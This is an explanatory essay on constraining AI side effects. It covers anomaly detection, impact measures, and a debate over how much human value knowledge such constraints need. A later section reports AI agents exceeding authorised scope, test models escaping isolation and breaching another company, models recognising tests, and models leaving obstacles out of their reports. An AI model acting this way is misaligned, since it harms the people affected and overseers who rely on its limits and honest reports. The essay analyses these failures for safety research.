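Density models detect anomalies better in tables of features than in photographs. Kim and colleagues tested one on 47 tables, most with fewer than 100 features. On average, a normal item scored higher than an anomaly 86% of the time, the best result among the 14 methods compared. The figure fell below 50% for only one table, which was difficult for most of the other methods too. For photographs, they quote a figure of 6.4% for the Glow model, with CIFAR-10 images as the normal items and house numbers as the anomalies.

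This supports Armstrong's plan to have programmers supply the features. But a short list of features doesn't guarantee success. When Kim and colleagues reduced photographs to 30 components, one model's result rose from 8% to 35%, which is still worse than guessing. They also attribute the good results on tabular data to weak correlations between features, whereas the features of a dining room can be strongly correlated.

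Researchers increasingly combine several signals to detect unfamiliar images. Some detectors add noise to an image and measure how accurately a model trained on normal images removes it. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that this can fail too, because noise may be easier to remove from unfamiliar images. It adds a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the image. The combination improved average detection by about six percentage points over the strongest earlier methods.

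A detector that performs well on average can still fail badly in some cases. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors based on models that connect images with text. They used 17 collections of familiar images and set each detector to accept 95% of them. Every detector then accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar images for at least one of these collections. Requiring an image to pass several checks reduced these errors on average. They advise testing a detector again whenever the setting changes, which is difficult for a robot that has to recognise the change by itself.

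Test results also depend on what researchers count as unfamiliar. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) finds that a detector's performance can vary considerably with the examples used to adjust it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to do worse than chance, scoring 0.326, because the supposedly unfamiliar documents were also in its training data. After the researchers corrected the test, it scored 0.911.

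### Renovations, new habits and old damage

A detector that correctly flags unfamiliar things can still interfere with a system's work, because many new things are legitimate. A household robot, for example, should cope with repainted walls, even though they make every camera image unusual. Li and colleagues distinguish between noticing a change and continuing to work well despite it. They trained an image classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar examples, and its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

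Franklin and colleagues consider retraining during use essential because the world changes and models get worse over time. How quickly a model adapts depends partly on whose records it combines. Suppose a restaurant's model covers 1,000 diners, five of whom left unfed after their sushi disappeared. A new regular then takes sushi home in a box 20 times. The probability that sushi disappears and the diner leaves unfed rises from 0.005 to about 0.025, but the penalty compared with an untouched dish is still 2.7α. A separate model for each diner would learn the habit much faster. If an agent kept taking one diner's food, that diner's model would also quickly learn to treat this as normal, unless the features recorded who took it.

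Updating from the robot's own surroundings creates the same difficulty at home. Suppose the robot adjusts its model by 2% each day towards what it observes:

Q_new = 0.98 · Q_old + 0.02 · (today's state)

At first, a broken vase has a probability of 1%. If the robot breaks the vase and nobody replaces it, a broken vase becomes more normal than an intact one after 34 days. After 60 days, the robot would gain about 0.9α by breaking a replacement.

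If the owner had moved the sofa instead, the robot would need the same 34 days to prefer the new position, assuming the old one also started at 99%. At an update rate of 10% a day, it would accept the sofa's new position within a week, but it would accept the broken vase just as quickly. No update rate can distinguish the two changes, because the model records only that something changed and stayed changed.

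The designer could update the model using only changes that the robot did not cause. This requires an inaction baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Some damage would still affect the model indirectly. If the robot breaks a vase, the owner may stop buying flowers, and the model would record a house without flowers as the owner's choice.

The robot could also ask the owner before accepting a lasting change. This works for a sofa that the owner remembers moving, but less well for a floor that the robot wears down by a fraction of a millimetre a week, since the owner may not have noticed. Comparing the floor with the original records, as Armstrong recommends for rules, would reveal the wear. It would also flag every renovation since then, so the robot would have to remember which changes the owner had approved.

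## How much knowledge of human values the constraint needs

A robot that remembers which renovations its owner approved is relying on the owner's judgement. It also relies on the judgement of its designer, who chooses the features, reference data and exemptions. Armstrong hoped that an agent could avoid side effects without a full utility function, but researchers disagree about how much of one it needs. Some expect a general grasp of ordinary norms and a habit of asking to be enough, but Armstrong has argued that a powerful agent would need to know nearly everything people value.

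Krakovna told AXRP that an *impact measure*, a rule that scores how much an agent has changed the world, probably can't be useful if it is *value-agnostic*, meaning it ignores what people want. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, who thinks it is hard for a measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. A measure can easily be objective and safe without being useful. Suppose a robot gets a reward of at most 1 for crossing a room and a penalty of 1.01 for doing anything except standing still. The penalty doesn't refer to human values and prevents all damage, but it also keeps the robot from ever crossing the room.

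Daniel Filan gave the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the weather on Earth a year later. Most people wouldn't count that as a side effect, but they would count a hurricane that an AI had deliberately steered into a major city. A measure that adds up only physical differences might give both the same score.

### The bucket beside the pool

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that has to wade through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and on the fastest route the robot kicks it into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from that in the pool.

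How hard the damage is to undo depends on why the water matters to people, even though the robot makes the same movement each time. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by dipping the bucket back in. If an industrial process needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died, nothing can restore it.

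The robot shouldn't always avoid the bucket. If nobody wants the water and the errand is urgent, it ought to kick the bucket over. Armstrong argues that almost every action does irreversible harm by the standards of some possible set of preferences, so an agent that avoided all such harm would do nothing.

In the comments, Michael Cohen suggested that attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the agent could still do other tasks, might separate some of these cases without any information about human preferences. Suppose each of the other tasks needs a bucketful of water with the original salt content, and each step of delay multiplies the task's value by 0.99. Plain water takes two steps to replace, so spilling it lowers the value from 1 to 0.98, a penalty of 0.02. If the industrial mixture takes 200 steps to remake, spilling it lowers the value to 0.13, a penalty of 0.87.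 The agent doesn't need to be told about industry for the penalties to differ.

The bath water, however, would also get a penalty of only 0.02, because other water with the same salts would work equally well for these tasks. A designer could add a task that needs that particular water, but that would tell the agent about somebody's preferences.

Krakovna replied that an impact measure doesn't have to be value-agnostic, as long as it needs less information about preferences than learning people's values in general. If there is a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer can give the penalty a low weight so the robot runs straight through. The designer can also give some states more weight than others, perhaps using weights the agent infers from how people have left the environment. Armstrong agreed that low impact requires knowing some human preferences but not all of them, since people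 with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

Krakovna was less certain when she spoke on the AXRP podcast. She didn't know whether learning a value-laden impact measure would be easier than learning values outright, but she thought a separate term for low impact might make the reward easier for people to interpret.

A model of normal conditions learns about preferences from records of how people live. If people at public pools often tip buckets out, the model will permit the kick. It will also permit the robot to spill the bath water, unless one of the model's features records whose water it was.

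### Large effects that nobody minds

In a 2021 post, Armstrong imagined a superintelligent AI that discovers its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. All living people together weigh less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth, so their deaths would be a trivial change compared with the mass involved. An AI that minimised displaced mass might therefore kill everyone if that helped it rebalance the planet.

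A commenter objected that people aren't indifferent to large effects such as changes in the weather, and leave them to luck only because they can't control them. If an AI could make an apple fall off a table by running a fan, and knew the fan would also steer a hurricane into a city, it would have to care about the weather. Armstrong answered that people would still be mostly indifferent to changes that preserve most features, such as the same weather arriving six days later.

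His own feature-preserving reward handles these cases fairly well. Weather that arrives six days late is about as probable under Q as before, so it brings almost no penalty. A world without people has a probability near zero, even if the change moves very little mass. This works because someone chose features that describe things like people and weather.

Some researchers would still prefer a value-neutral measure, because it might keep working when an agent's knowledge of values is wrong. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argues that a robust value-sensitive measure would be as hard to build as an aligned AI, since an agent that minimised it would be aligned. He adds that this argument assumes the measure indicates which changes are good. A measure that only showed how much people mind a change would require less.

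According to Arbital's *Low impact*, which parts of the world an agent should leave alone depends on human values in complicated ways, but "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an agent could learn with a manageable amount of training. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* suggests looking for a simpler quantity that is never smaller than the impact people care about. An agent that kept this quantity low couldn't do great harm, even if it was sometimes too cautious. But to protect the bath water, the quantity would have to be high for disturbing any bucket that might contain something precious, so the robot would again never move.

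### From some values to nearly all of them

Armstrong's 2021 post goes further than his earlier comments on the bucket. It discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's test task, in which an AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cells on a plate and do nothing else. Any AI that could do this would be powerful enough to transform the world.

Armstrong argues that such an AI can't copy the strawberry and do nothing else. It may have to order materials, people will react to its existence, and even its smallest movements will eventually change the weather. So its designers can only ask that its effects not be large or dangerous, and the example of the orbits shows that what counts as large or dangerous depends on human values. If the AI builds nanobots to copy the strawberry, it also has to decide whether people may use them afterwards, and which people. On this view, every decision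 trades some effects against others.

The AI must also judge situations beyond human experience, even if only to avoid them. The concepts behind its goals may break down in those situations, a problem called model splintering that Armstrong discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He told one commenter that making even a cup of tea without destroying the world would require a superintelligent AI to know so much about acceptable trade-offs that it might as well be fully aligned.

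Shah accepted that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values but called this a very weak conclusion. The participants disagreed about whether an AI needs to know nearly all human values. None of them seriously defended an AI that knew nothing about values.

### Norms, questions and neutral effects

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared two instructions that Alice might give a personal assistant. The first is to help her as much as possible while making very sure to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. The second is to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximise it in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thought the first job was basically doable, but the second was very hard and could end in disaster if the function contained a mistake.

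Byrnes suspected that Armstrong was treating values as a long list. Alice likes having all her teeth, watching football and seeing a pretty view from her window, and each item takes the designer some effort to add. If the AI needed most of the list to be cautious, the designer might as well finish it. Byrnes instead expected an AI to learn a single broad concept from watching videos, namely what people widely regard as uncontroversial and compatible with prevailing norms. The designer would then have to make the AI want to stay within that concept. More complicated norms would require more videos, but no more effort from the designer. Learning all of Alice's quirks would be much harder.

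In Byrnes's sketch, the AI may take an action if the action is less than a 1% match for ideas such as "I'm causing destruction" or "the supervisor wouldn't like this". If no action passes, the AI does nothing. People are then responsible for keeping it out of jobs where doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving a car or running the electric grid.

Shah's alternative was for the AI to behave like a well-motivated human assistant. Armstrong asked what an AI should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in an unfamiliar state. Shah answered that it should describe both possibilities to the people it works for and ask which they prefer. If their answer depends on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how they want to be consulted. If that fails too, it can choose at random or take an average. Shah expected that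 failures caused by ignorance of human values would be unlikely, unimportant or avoidable by asking.

Another commenter suggested that recognising a morally neutral effect might be easier than recognising an improvement. Armstrong replied that a neutral action can involve trade-offs, so the AI would still have to weigh good effects against bad ones.

This answer is right about some actions but not others. Hardly anyone would care if a robot moved a vase to another shelf. But cutting down a hedge to widen a path is neutral only if the better path makes up for the lost hedge, and the robot can't judge that without knowing how much people value each. An agent could avoid such comparisons by taking only actions whose effects are each negligible. Most household jobs can probably be done that way, but copying a strawberry cell by cell probably can't.

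### What the two sides assume

Armstrong replied to Byrnes and Shah in a follow-up post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* He argued against Byrnes that actions can look ordinary and have ordinary results but work in an extraordinary way. For example, an AI makes a normal-looking video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, but its colour scheme happens to hypnotise that particular viewer. A model with the features "showed a video" and "viewer persuaded" would not detect anything unusual.

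Byrnes answered that this would be a problem if people graded the AI's behaviour and training rewarded it for high grades, because the AI might learn only to look helpful. He meant for the AI to apply its own concept of normal behaviour to the whole plan, as the AI understands it. If it knows that the colours work by hypnosis, that knowledge is part of the plan, so the plan fails the test. The proposal therefore depends on whether designers can connect a concept inside the AI to its motivation, which is a different skill from grading its results.

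Another commenter warned that searching for plans that satisfy written criteria tends to find plans that violate unwritten ones. The written criteria might work as a final check, but the AI shouldn't use them to generate its plans. A quantilizer partly meets this condition because it draws its plans from a model of what people do.

Armstrong disagreed with Shah, arguing that an AI needs to know a lot about values just to decide when to ask. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. He also doubted that a rule requiring feedback would restrain a hostile superintelligence, which might satisfy the rule by filling the universe with imitation humans who always gave it feedback.

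A model of normal conditions could help a robot avoid crushing a cat against a wall, even if the robot doesn't know what a cat is worth. Suppose the robot asks its owner whenever it predicts an outcome with a probability below one in 1,000. Cats are rarely crushed against walls, so the robot would ask first. But it would also ask before leaving a chair facing the wall, if chairs rarely stand that way. An owner who had to answer many such questions might start approving everything without reading it.

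The owner also may not be able to trust the question. Byrnes worried that an AI might phrase questions to get particular answers. He suggested that the part of the AI that chooses its actions should not also word the questions. Instead, the AI would send a record of its internal data, and people would examine it with tools for interpreting neural networks before deciding whether to change the AI's motivation.

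The two sides moved closer during the exchange. In the follow-up, Armstrong writes that everyone agrees an AI can be aligned without knowing all human values, as long as it knows enough to deduce the others when it needs them. They still disagreed about two premises. First, Byrnes and Shah assume that an agent in doubt can usually stop or ask, while Armstrong has in mind an agent so powerful that every option has consequences nobody has judged. Second, Byrnes and Shah assume that designers can make an AI want to respect norms, or to consult people honestly, without first teaching it most of what people value. Armstrong thinks that desire is hard to separate from the knowledge.

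### What language-model agents do

Language models offer a partial test of Byrnes's proposal, because they learn about ordinary expectations from enormous amounts of text. In the 2021 discussion, Shah remarked that OpenAI's GPT-3, released the previous year, already contained a great deal of knowledge about human values, possibly more than he had. Making an agent act on such knowledge is harder.

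A newer model isn't necessarily better at staying within the user's intent. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond that intent in coding tasks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

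Even if a model had a 0% failure rate in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra still received flags for more serious misbehaviour, though about half as many as Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that models can sometimes recognise a test, which limits what these results show about other situations.

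The improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back, which Shah's assistant is supposed to avoid.

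Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into difficulty, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Byrnes had earlier warned of one side of this trade-off, that a cautious AI might be paralysed by indecision. A designer faces the same trade-off when setting the weight on a side-effect penalty.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is a bad sign for any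 plan that relies on asking people, because they can't give useful answers if the agent hides what went wrong.

According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm either, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring its models during training.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model that knows human norms will behave well without much further work. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's proposal, which is to connect a model's own concept of normal behaviour directly to its motivation. Nobody at OpenAI has claimed to have done this. OpenAI lists its grading during reinforcement learning among the areas it improved for Astra, and Byrnes expected training on grades to produce an AI that only looks helpful.

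The figures also cover only what the agents did, so they don't show whether an agent recognised that it was overstepping. To test this, researchers would have to give a model the same cases both as questions and as tasks. Suppose a model labelled an action out of bounds in 95% of cases but took it in 48%. In at least 43% of cases, it would have taken an action it had labelled out of bounds. More text about human norms would do little to help such a model, but teaching the norms might be enough for one that had recognised only half of the cases.

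A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. In Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office, one model's habit of asking depended on familiar tool names.

An agent can also exceed its authority without doing anything unusual. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. People read public websites all the time, so a model of normal conditions probably wouldn't flag this access. Whether an agent has permission depends on its instructions, which aren't part of a record of what usually happens.

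### When the usual state is bad

Staying close to normal conditions protects people only if those conditions are acceptable. Suppose 90% of the workshops along a river dump their used solvent into the water, and 10% pay a company to collect it. An agent that manages a workshop and scores outcomes by log Q loses 2.2α by choosing collection, because collection is nine times rarer than dumping. Dumping is also cheaper, so a task reward for low costs favours it too.

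A plain impact penalty would do better here. The workshop would produce no solvent if the agent did nothing, so the penalty would count any solvent in the river as the agent's impact. A penalty that applies only to outcomes less normal than the inaction baseline would not count it, because polluting workshops are normal on this river. That version keeps a robot in a recycling plant from pulling old vases off the belt, but it also leaves locally common harms unpenalized.

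Small, common harms can add up. Suppose the river can absorb 500 litres a day and people already pour in 400. If 200 agents each add the usual litre, the total exceeds the limit, although no agent has behaved unusually. A designer who tests one agent at a time would miss the problem.

Neglect is harder to detect because the harm comes from things that don't happen. In a care home where residents usually wait an hour for help, a robot trained on the home's records would treat an hour as normal. A heavy penalty on unusual outcomes would discourage it from responding within five minutes. A quantilizer would do better if its task reward function rewarded prompt help, since it would copy the fastest helpers in the records. But it couldn't be faster than all of them.

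The proposal to follow norms has an advantage over counting frequencies when a common practice is harmful. In Armstrong's summary, people would grade behaviour as typically good, typically bad or weird. Tipping solvent into a river can be both typical and bad, a combination that Q can't represent. A language model could learn that such a practice is common but unpopular, because people who live beside polluted rivers complain about them in writing.

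That would not be enough where most people approve of the harm or disagree about it. In early nineteenth-century Britain, many young children worked in cotton mills, and an agent trained on the writing of the time would have found both defenders and critics of the practice. If it had to avoid anything controversial, it might have refused to hire children, but it would also have refused to take them out of the mills, leaving them at work.

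A constraint on side effects can't settle such questions, since it is meant to limit what the agent changes beyond its task. If people want a cleaner river or faster help, they have to include it in the task and either exempt it from the penalty or reward it enough to outweigh the penalty. To do that, they must already have noticed that something normal is wrong.
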